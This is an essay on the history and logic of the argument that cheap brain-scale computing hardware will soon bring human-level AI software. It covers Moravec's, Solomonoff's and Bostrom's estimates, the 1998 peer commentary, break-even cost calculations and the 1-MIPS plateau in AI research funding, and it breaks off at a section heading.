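# Whether cheap brain-scale hardware brings human-level AI software soon after, and the economic incentive to replace paid labour

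## The argument and the units it is stated in

The hardware argument is a way of forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work employers pay people for, at least as well as they do. Computing has become cheaper for about a century, steadily enough that forecasters feel able to extend the trend. They reason that at some date a machine that performs as many operations per second as a human brain will cost less than a worker, and that soon afterwards somebody will write the programs that let it do the worker's job. An early version is Hans Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). A companion claim is that AI's long record of disappointment proves little, because few people had good reason to try to build human-level AI without such machines.

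### The premises

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, put the argument into a form that is easy to take apart. They credited versions of it to Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. In paraphrase:

1. **Hardware premise.** Computers will go on improving exponentially, so within several decades more processing power than a human brain's will be inexpensive.
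2. **Software premise.** If that much power were inexpensive, people would probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. **Conclusion.** Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

"Software" here covers everything AI needs besides computers: algorithms, training methods, data and trained models. "Brain-scale hardware" means computers able to do as many operations per second as researchers estimate a brain does.

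The argument reaches its date by adding a lag for the software to the year in which the hardware becomes cheap. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises the same work with different illustrative figures, putting cheap hardware by 2040 and the software within 30 years, which gives a date of 2070. (This version adds a further step, from human-level AI to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI.) The two statements of the argument come from the same year and share an author, but their lags differ by a decade, which suggests that nobody had measured the lag firmly.

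Price records support the hardware premise, though the trend could break. There is no comparable record for the lag between hardware and software. Sandberg thought the hardware premise "pretty plausible" and noted that critics usually attack the software premise, arguing that having an amazing machine does not mean knowing how to program it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, raises the same objection, and adds that Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both anticipated it and offered further arguments. The dispute is over how strong those further arguments are. "Hardware sufficiency" here means that affordable brain-scale hardware exists, whether or not anyone can program it. The software premise is then the claim that hardware sufficiency cannot last long without human-level AI.

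### Why software might follow

People accept the software premise for at least three reasons, often all at once. These reasons are worth separating because different facts would count against each.

In its pure form, the argument is that hardware was the only thing missing, so human-level AI should arrive roughly when some rich laboratory first gets a big enough machine, whatever it costs. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, comes close to this when he writes that the AI of the 1970s "couldn't possibly have succeeded at that stage", since its computers had about the power of an insect's nervous system. But he did not rely on the pure form, and separately estimated when neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, describes the pure case as one in which the brain runs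 on easy algorithmic ideas and anyone with enough hardware need only try a little. She adds that if we were sure brain-scale hardware had already arrived uneventfully, we could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important. It is hard to be sure, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ widely.

The incentive premise is about money. It holds that cheap brain-scale hardware makes human-level software so profitable that somebody will soon write it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. He concluded that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. Bostrom describes no such threshold, and expects "enormous economic payoffs" at every step along the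 way. Both versions make the forecast depend on wages, which it would not if hardware were all that was missing. In Moravec's version, spending on AI should rise as the machine's cost approaches the worker's, and the software should follow the spending. Either step can fail, since investors may not respond, or their spending may not produce the necessary discoveries.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned that last link in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He observed that if adding more researchers carried no penalty, the best plan would be to stop all research now and "hire millions of researchers the day the hardware is cheap enough". He argued that a forecast of this kind is incomplete until it specifies how the rate of successful trials depends on both the number of researchers and the power of their machines.

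Faster computers can also lead to better software by letting researchers run more experiments, or larger ones. Moravec told Hanson that under current circumstances he thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". His examples included programs for reading printed text. Good ones, with hand-built feature detectors, appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS (a unit explained below) at the end of the 1980s, and programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples followed once computers passed 100 MIPS. If experiments are the mechanism, progress should track the computers researchers use, regardless of wages and long before any machine costs less than a worker. Hanson was unconvinced by the choice of cases. He objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had gone into fields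 where they thought the limit was knowledge. *Research topic*, a list of proposed studies from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, suggests a cleaner test, which is to find an application whose hardware stayed constant for years and then jumped, and check what happened to its performance.

All three reasons show up in a toy model that Moravec built during the exchange. He supposed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, that a 100-MIPS computer costs the same, that the price of computing power halves every year, and that full AI needs 100 million MIPS. If a thousand researchers each have $100,000 a year to spend on computing, they get sufficient machines in year 20. If the funder dismisses all but ten of them and spends the savings on supercomputers, those ten get sufficient machines in year 14. Moravec did not believe they would succeed by then, because he thought ten people could not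 do enough trial and error, so even in his view hardware was not the only missing part. If they did succeed, it might still take years for a market to develop, because few applications are worth $10 million a year.

### What past failure is worth

The low-effort claim is that little serious work on human-level AI took place before brain-scale hardware existed, so past failure tells us little about how hard the software is. The inference holds if the effort really was small, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the software takes either 20 or 200 years of full-scale effort on average, and we initially think the two equally likely. If everything researchers did before cheap hardware adds up to one year of full-scale effort, failure so far was about 95% likely in the easier case and 99.5% likely in the harder one. Seeing that failure should raise our probability for the harder case only from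 50% to about 51%. But if the same work adds up to 40 years of full-scale effort, the probability should rise to about 86%. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how much effort researchers actually made, which is a historical question.

The claim also weakens the forecast it is meant to defend. If nobody has tried in earnest, there is no track record of how fast the software comes when people do, and "within two decades" needs some other support. Bostrom called his own estimate of fifteen years for the neuroscience "a wild guess", and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

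The low-effort claim has a stronger form, in which few people tried, and a weaker one, in which many people tried but on computers that made much of their work useless. Two of Moravec's early essays fit the weaker form. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) wrote that computers remained much stupider than people in most areas, and added, "Not for lack of trying." In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that machines far too small for the job had caused researchers to misdirect their work. The weaker form is harder to check, because a historian can count researchers and budgets but has to judge how much of their work would have carried over to a larger machine.

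### Operations, MIPS and FLOP/s

An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as an addition. Neurons do not add numbers the way a chip does, so any figure for the brain depends on a convention for what counts as one. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, by 100 signals per second, by 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec estimated how much computing it takes to do the retina's job, scaled that up to the volume of the whole brain, and got 10¹⁴, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

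Moravec's estimate for the brain was 100 million MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, then the common measure for general-purpose computers. Sandberg complained in the same peer commentary that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the chip's design. Moravec answered that the benchmarks he used usually agreed to within a factor of about two. Later writers mostly prefer FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are arithmetic steps on numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Grace converts MIPS to FLOP/s with an empirical rule from earlier work by Sandberg and Bostrom, in which millions of FLOP/s equal 2.3 × MIPS⁰·⁸⁹. That puts Moravec's estimate at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

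The conversion is rough, but this hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about the brain. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. That computing power is enough only if the machine also has sufficient memory, moves data fast enough to keep its processors busy, and runs the right software.

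FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres per second, and FLOP measures a quantity, like litres. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years (roughly 10⁹ seconds) performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes how Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report on AI timelines, used this total as one of several guesses at how much computation it might take to train a human-level system.

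### Running, training and experimenting

That last step, from operating a brain to training one, matters a great deal for the argument. Running compute is the computation a finished system uses as it works, while training compute is the computation used to produce the system, typically by adjusting it over an enormous number of examples. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Moravec anticipated this difference in 1998, when he expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor and then copy the results into each machine.

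Experiment compute is used to test ideas before a final training run, and it can cost more than the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips sit idle more of the time during experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, cites press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on inference, which means running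 models.

The classic hardware premise concerns only the compute needed to run a human-level system. A computer that could run such a system for less than a wage might be far too small to train one, let alone to support the experiments needed to work out what to train. In that case, sufficient hardware to run the system would arrive on schedule, but the software would still have to wait for more hardware. Training does help the argument in one way, because, as Carlsmith points out, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A laboratory can therefore solve part of the software problem by buying computation and data.

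### The break-even price

"Cheap" needs a definition too, and for the incentive premise the natural one is "cheaper than a worker". The hourly cost of an artificial worker is

*hardware price ÷ useful hours in the hardware's life + cost of power per hour*

and the break-even price is the hardware price at which this sum equals the hourly wage. Rearranged, it is (wage − power) × useful hours.

A hypothetical machine costs $80,000, does 20,000 hours of useful work before it wears out or becomes obsolete, and uses $1 of electricity an hour. Spread over those hours, the purchase price is $4 an hour, so the total cost is $5 an hour. This is far less than the $25 an hour a worker costs, and the owner could have paid up to $24 × 20,000 = $480,000 for the machine and broken even. If there is only enough work to fill 5,000 hours, the total cost rises to $17 an hour and the break-even price drops to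 $120,000.

The choice of price threshold for brain-scale hardware moves forecasts by years. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) values an hour of human work at $100 and assumes the machine runs around the clock for three years, which would justify spending $2.6 million on hardware. Moravec had put the threshold at about $1,000. Grace calculated that a $1,000 "brain" used 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, and could not see why anyone would wait for it to become that cheap. She expected somebody to build the AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million, if not sooner. She assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years, so the thousandfold difference between her threshold and Moravec's amounts to twelve years.

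Applying the formula to brain-scale hardware also assumes that software gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. Software might do much worse or better, so human-level AI might need far more computing than a brain, or far less. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) illustrates this with the board game Go, in which a weak program on a great deal of hardware can compete with a strong program on little.

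The formula also has no term for training and experiments, which a developer pays for once and recovers over every hour of work sold. In the invented example, the gap between wage and running cost is $20 an hour. A developer who sold 100 million hours a year, the work of about 50,000 full-time employees, and kept the whole gap would take in $2 billion above running costs, and could spend up to that much on the software without losing money. Real developers would keep less, since customers want a saving and rivals would undercut the price. The incentive premise depends on this surplus, which grows as hardware gets cheaper until running costs are negligible. After that, only higher wages or more hours sold can raise it.

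## First statements of the argument, 1975 to 1998

In the early 1970s, Moravec was a student at Stanford trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, and the laboratory's machine was far too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he first wrote up an estimate of the brain's computing power in 1974. His estimate was about a trillion operations per second, and he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble that much in ten years for a few billion dollars. This first version of his argument did not involve wages.

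### Raw power

In the 1976 essay, Moravec argued that intelligence is easier to build than people assume, and that existing computers were about a million times too weak for it. He supported the first claim by reasoning that if intelligence had evolved several times, engineers should be able to build it too. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves, yet a small octopus can work out how to uncork a bowl to reach the lobster inside. Birds also evolved much of their intelligence separately from mammals.

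He reached the factor of a million in two ways. First, he estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as sharpening edges, on images of a million points each. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this figure by about a factor of ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. Second, he counted 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change state a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits of change per second, compared with about ten million for a PDP-10.

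A small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 then cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would bring the total to $1 million by 1986.

Moravec used an analogy to aircraft to explain how researchers could write the program. A designer with a weak engine has to get everything about the wing right, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the designer can make refinements later. Moravec believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only machines powerful enough to run them. He also expected bigger machines to let researchers test rival schemes and to take over some of the programming.

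Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was not persuaded. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, thought that current ideas might fail even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. He called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false" and proposed testing it on a single picture. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 needed only 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one image as thoroughly as the visual system does, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would need about nine hours, so if the brute-force program existed, Moravec could demonstrate it by running it overnight.

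This is a good objection, and it applies well beyond vision. A slow computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so lack of speed alone cannot explain why nobody can show the program working even once. But a faster computer does allow more attempts. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec described a program he was writing to steer a vehicle around obstacles by camera. It took several minutes per image, and he could often judge a change to the program only after tens of images, so each trial took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program another ten or a hundred times slower, and a trial would then have taken days or weeks. This makes a reasonable case that hardware was holding research back, but it does not show that the solutions were already known. McCarthy was willing to accept something like this weaker claim, granting that the shortest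 path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

Moravec brought wages into the argument in 1978, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He calculated that matching a brain would take 10,000 of the best scientific computers at $10 million each, and called the $100 billion total "an offer easily refused". He thought cheaper computing and specialised circuits should bring the price of a human-equivalent machine down to a year's salary within twenty years. He also expected demand for robots to rise as human labour became more expensive.

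He had much less evidence about when the software would be ready. He noted that evolution took about 300 million years for each step from the first neurons to worms, then to simple vertebrates, then to humans. Engineers had taken about 30 years for each step from electronic switching in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" in 1980, so by analogy the step corresponding to humans should come in 2010. In *Today's Computers* he assumed that software development "keeps pace" with hardware, and added that this should get easier because big computers help programmers a great deal.

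### Solomonoff's missing theory

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the difficulty somewhere else. Ray Solomonoff had trained as a physicist and spent his career on the mathematics of inductive inference, which is the problem of drawing general conclusions from examples. He divided the history of AI, past and future, into seven milestones:

- **A:** the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth, where he thought modern AI began.
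- **B:** a general theory of problem solving, including how a machine should learn, invent and test new concepts, and store information usefully.
- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and make use of the contents.
- **E:** a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields for which its makers designed it, such as mathematics and science.
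- **F:** a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity.

He considered the general theory "the most critical bottleneck". He thought finding it might take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Self-improvement and reading could follow within five or ten years, and milestone E a few years later. If "a few" means three, E would arrive between 1995 and 2023 on his likelier figures. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about when someone would find the theory.

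Solomonoff guessed that hardware with a brain's computing power cost $10 million in 1985, and he assumed that the price would halve every four years. At that rate, it would fall to about $300,000 in 2005 and $10,000 in 2025. In an afterthought, he said his 1985 estimate might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would delay each of these prices by 6 to 13 years at the same rate of decline.

He did not use these prices in his forecast for the theory. Shulman and Sandberg later credited him with a version of the hardware argument, but he never wrote that cheap computing would lead people to develop the missing software. He complained that too few people were working on general theory, and that the commercial success of expert systems, which apply a large stock of facts about one field, had "lured many bright graduate students away" into industrial work. By his account, profit was drawing effort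 towards products that would sell in 1985 and away from the discovery he thought human-level AI required. If he was right, this is a serious problem for the incentive premise, which requires investors to fund the missing idea as well as the products closest to sale. But he was describing his own field from memory, and his own work was part of the neglected theory, so his account deserves somewhat less weight.

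He had similar doubts about Japan's "fifth generation" project, which aimed to load many expert systems into one very large, fast computer. He conceded that this might produce something superficially like milestone E without a theory. But expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, and he suspected that much of the interesting thinking people do is unconscious and works differently.

Money becomes important in Solomonoff's account only after the software exists. He wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, counting the original human community as 1. He wrote *x* for the computing power a dollar buys and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then

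*dc/dt = R x*

*d(ln x)/dt = A c*

The first equation describes spending that adds artificial scientists at the current price. In the second, computing improves at a rate proportional to the number of scientists working on it, with *A* set to 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 halves the price every four years. As the number of scientists grows, computing gets cheaper, so the same spending adds more of them, and *c* goes to infinity in a finite time.

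His calculation starts in 2025, when he expected 10,000 brain-sized machines to cost $100 million. With spending of $10 million a year (*R* = 0.1), the equations reach infinity about 11 years later. Ten times the spending cuts this to 4.6 years, and a tenth of the spending extends it to 21.5. He took the infinity to mean that the equations break down near that point, but still thought a hundredfold increase in 11 years very likely. Neither equation has a variable for finding the general theory, so extra money shortens the last stage of his timetable but doesn't speed up the search for the theory, which is the bottleneck.

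### From the retina to the $1,000 brain

Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) sets out a rough plan for getting the software without a general theory. He expected robots to acquire abilities in about the order that animals did. General-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile would appear between 2000 and 2010. Their successors would learn from reward and punishment in the 2010s, rehearse tasks in simulation in the 2020s and reason in the 2030s. Robots in 1991 cost as much as houses and had only a few profitable uses, such as spot-welding cars, but he thought even those few were encouraging research. He expected the industry eventually to become perhaps the largest on earth. Each stage of the plan would produce something useful to sell, so no investor would have to pay for a complete artificial human.

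The 1998 paper contains his best-known estimate of the brain. Moravec began with the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's work is therefore worth a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
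3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's. At the same amount of computing per unit of volume, it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step is the least certain. Moravec later recounted that in the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold.

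The estimate also depends on very good software. 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of about a thousand neurons do. Programmers would first have to find out what those assemblies do and how to reproduce it with little computation. If they could only copy the brain neuron by neuron, they would need a bigger computer, so the date when hardware becomes sufficient depends partly on progress in software.

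Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two figures consistent.

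The check is weaker than it looks, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain for chess. A brain worth 10 billion MIPS would fit the numbers just as well if his efficiency were one in 3,000, which seems no less plausible. The comparison also assumes that Kasparov and Deep Blue got equal value from each unit of computing, although Deep Blue won by searching vastly more positions than any human considers.

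Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because their owners needed them for physical simulations that no number of people could do by hand. He thought humanlike machines would have to wait until "their 'brains' cost about $1,000". He did not derive this figure, which is far below the year's salary he had named in 1978.

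In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) extended the price trend and estimated that brain-scale hardware would become cheap in the 2020s. He wrote that cheap personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997. A further millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, which would last until 2017 at the yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s, or until 2027 at the eighteen-month doubling of the 1980s.

In 1974 he had hoped for brain-scale hardware by about 1984, but over the next 24 years he moved that date some forty years later. In the 1970s he reckoned that computing became ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for ten years of the change. Most of the change came from the budget he assumed, which fell from a few billion dollars of public money to the $1,000 price of a home computer. That drop of roughly three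 millionfold accounts for more than thirty years.

He was less clear about when human-level AI itself would arrive. He compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048, which implies a lag of about two decades after the cheap hardware. But in a reply to a commentator, he described himself as working patiently towards "AI around 2020".

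Moravec defended the hardware trend with an argument from incentives. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips were close to their limits. Progress then sped up, because solutions had existed in research laboratories for years and the industry invested heavily in them once it needed them. "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," he concluded. The chip industry is a fair example, but nobody in 1998 had a laboratory version of a human mind, as engineers had for the chip solutions. Moravec could point to the brain as proof that such a mind was possible, and to the growing abilities of robots as evidence of progress. He blamed the slow progress before 1990 on computers that had stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years.

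### The peer commentary

The journal published comments on Moravec's paper together with his replies. David Villa opened the exchange most relevant to incentives by asking why twenty million dollars was too much to spend on reproducing human intelligence, when physicists spent far more on testing theories of particles. He argued that if that sum came close to human level, thirty or forty million might go beyond it, after which the machines could improve themselves and become very cheap.

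Villa had found a real gap in Moravec's argument. Moravec had weighed the price of a supercomputer against the value of one artificial person, but a program that works on one machine can be copied to every later machine, including the cheap ones. He knew this, because in the same paper he expected factories to train robots once and copy the results. His answer to Villa was mostly practical. He said the true cost would be hundreds of millions at least, and there was not "enough perceived need or plausibility that it would pay off". He thought atomic physics had been in the same position before the bomb. He also argued that a crash programme might gain only a few years, because computing power grew exponentially with time and only linearly with money. He hoped instead for a mass market in utility robots, which would attract investment "dwarfing any government program".

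Moravec assumed that investors respond to products that are already selling, not to a distant payoff, however large. That would explain why nobody was paying for human-level AI in 1998. It also makes the $1,000 threshold depend on what investors believe, because a company convinced of the distant payoff would have reason to start much sooner.

Hanson pressed Moravec on whether computing power was really the limit. Moravec replied that trial and error must be a feasible route to AI, since evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments". No laboratory could run close to that many trials of a robot, so the argument depends on his further claims that engineers had already repeated much of evolution's progress and could look to biology for some of the answers.

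Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and inferred that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. He seems to have got the direction wrong, because a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate, to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. His separate estimate, based on the wiring of the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec still preferred to scale by volume, arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one and should therefore maximise computing per unit of volume. Even Sandberg's higher figure would delay cheap brain-scale hardware by less than seven years if the price of computing halved annually.

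Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, thought the hardware might already be available. He guessed that an engineer could match Deep Blue's chess hardware by adding 256 reprogrammable chips, at about $20 each, to a good desktop computer, and could then reprogram the chips for other tasks. In that case, human-level AI was "merely" a matter of programming. Experience had made Moravec more cautious about special hardware. He had told Hanson that when he tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, communication delays limited it to about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer already gave him 20.

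Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, was surprised that Moravec put so much emphasis on speed. He pointed out that the fifth generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, "and not much came out of it". He wrote that speed was necessary but so was the right structure, and that researchers still did not know how to represent complex knowledge or common sense. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, while AI's computers had fallen short of the brain by a factor of a hundred million. His reply is a good reason to think scale is necessary, which Duch had already granted.

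### Bostrom's two clocks

Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, finished an early version of his paper in December 1997, the same month the journal received Moravec's. He used Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ as a lower bound. He also multiplied the number of neurons, synapses per neuron, firing rate and bits per signal, and got 2.5 × 10¹⁷ before rounding. He treated this as an upper bound because it assumes that no signal in the brain is redundant, whereas large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detectable above the noise.

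The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. The dates at which such machines would match a brain depend on how quickly their speed doubles:

| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | about 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, unrounded) | about 17 | 2015 | 2024 |

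These dates are for the world's best supercomputers. Bostrom thought it could take up to ten more years for leading AI researchers to get comparable machines, or less if funding agencies came to appreciate what human-level AI could do.

He planned to produce the software by copying the brain's general method of learning. This would require the learning rules, a suitable initial network and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply. He suspected that the brain uses only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that neuroscientists were close to identifying them. The initial network worried him more, because the project would become far harder if each mental ability depended on its own intricate, inherited wiring.

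Bostrom gave several reasons to think that the brain relies on a general learning system, which somebody could copy without cataloguing its contents. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, and the part that distinguishes humans evolved too quickly to contain much detailed design. This evidence doesn't show how long it would take to find the learning rules. For that, Bostrom had only a guess of fifteen years, which he supported by noting that computational neuroscience had barely existed fifteen years before.

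This gives Bostrom's forecast a different structure from Shulman and Sandberg's later one, in which software follows hardware after a lag. Bostrom estimates separately when the neuroscience will be ready (around 2012) and when the hardware will be (between 2004 and 2024), and human-level AI requires both. Cheaper computers help the neuroscience a little by allowing larger simulations, but his fifteen-year estimate for it does not depend on the price of computers or labour.

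Bostrom's passage about "enormous economic payoffs" addresses whether people would choose to develop superintelligence, given that it will one day be feasible. He was confident that they would, because he expected computer companies to keep investing under competitive pressure and consumers to want better medicines, entertainment and relief from boring or dangerous jobs. Armed forces had their own reasons, and there was no natural point at which opponents could call a halt. These are good reasons to expect people to build superintelligence once they know how, but they are not evidence that people will learn how by 2012, and Bostrom did not present them as such. He made the same distinction when writing about computer chips, warning that even if demand exists, knowing that something is physically possible "will still not tell us when it will happen".

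Bostrom added four postscripts over the next decade. In October 1998 he reported that IBM was to deliver a machine capable of 10¹³ operations per second in 2000, for $85 million, which was on schedule or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he thought hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected, and said software progress was harder to quantify. He also proposed that forecasters track how much computing a fixed sum can buy, and suggested $100 million, which is 100,000 times Moravec's threshold. Bostrom was asking when a well-funded project could first afford to build superintelligence, while Moravec wanted to know when an artificial worker would be a bargain.

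By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Bostrom noted in a postscript that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. If Moravec's estimate was right, this is evidence against the pure form of the hardware argument. It did not yet contradict Bostrom, because the time he had allowed for neuroscience to advance had seven years left. It was also only weak evidence against Moravec's view, since he had never expected the owners of such machines to use them for AI. Bostrom's postscript also described Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a small piece of cortex in great biological detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly a hundred times his own upper bound.

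In March 2008 he explained that he had deliberately promised only to outline "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century. He wrote that there was also a case against, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Interest in general AI had grown somewhat in the previous few years, he wrote, but there still appeared to have been no major breakthrough.

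## How hard people tried while computers were too small, 1956 to 2005

### The 1-MIPS plateau

The main evidence for the low-effort claim is the record of how much computing power AI researchers had. Moravec estimated that computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The price of a machine of roughly 1 MIPS fell from a few million dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of that decade and $1,000 in 1990. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. A later version of Moravec's chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, shows 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

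Moravec attributed the plateau mostly to funding. The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day because the field's pioneers promised great benefits to defence, commerce and government. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, and by 1960 funders would pay only for medium-sized machines. They might not have paid even for those if the Soviet satellite Sputnik had not made them fear another surprise. Military support then fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories spent most of the 1970s on the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Stanford's laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS model only because the manufacturer donated it.

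Funding improved in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it, and individual researchers enjoyed having their own computers instead of queuing for shared ones. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

Testimony by a former director of DARPA, the US defence research agency, supports him on the cuts. The director said the agency's funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and had not recovered by 1979, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a large DARPA programme.

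The chart shows the computing power behind each program, though, not the total. If machines become a thousand times cheaper and the budget stays the same, the field can buy a thousand times as many. Researchers can then try many ideas at once, but none that needs a more powerful machine. This fits the weaker form of the low-effort claim, that many people tried but on inadequate computers, much better than the stronger form.

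The order of events is also awkward for the stronger form. It says that people held back because their machines were too small. In Moravec's account they tried first, on the best machines in existence, and got small ones afterwards because the results were poor. (The results may of course have been poor because even the best machines were too small.)

Moravec gives the example of EQP, a theorem-proving program that in 1996 proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so at 1 MIPS it would have taken nearly five years. McCarthy had objected that a slow computer can still demonstrate a working program if left running long enough. That is true of EQP in principle, but few laboratories would have given up a computer for five years to a program that might find nothing.

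### Who got the large machines

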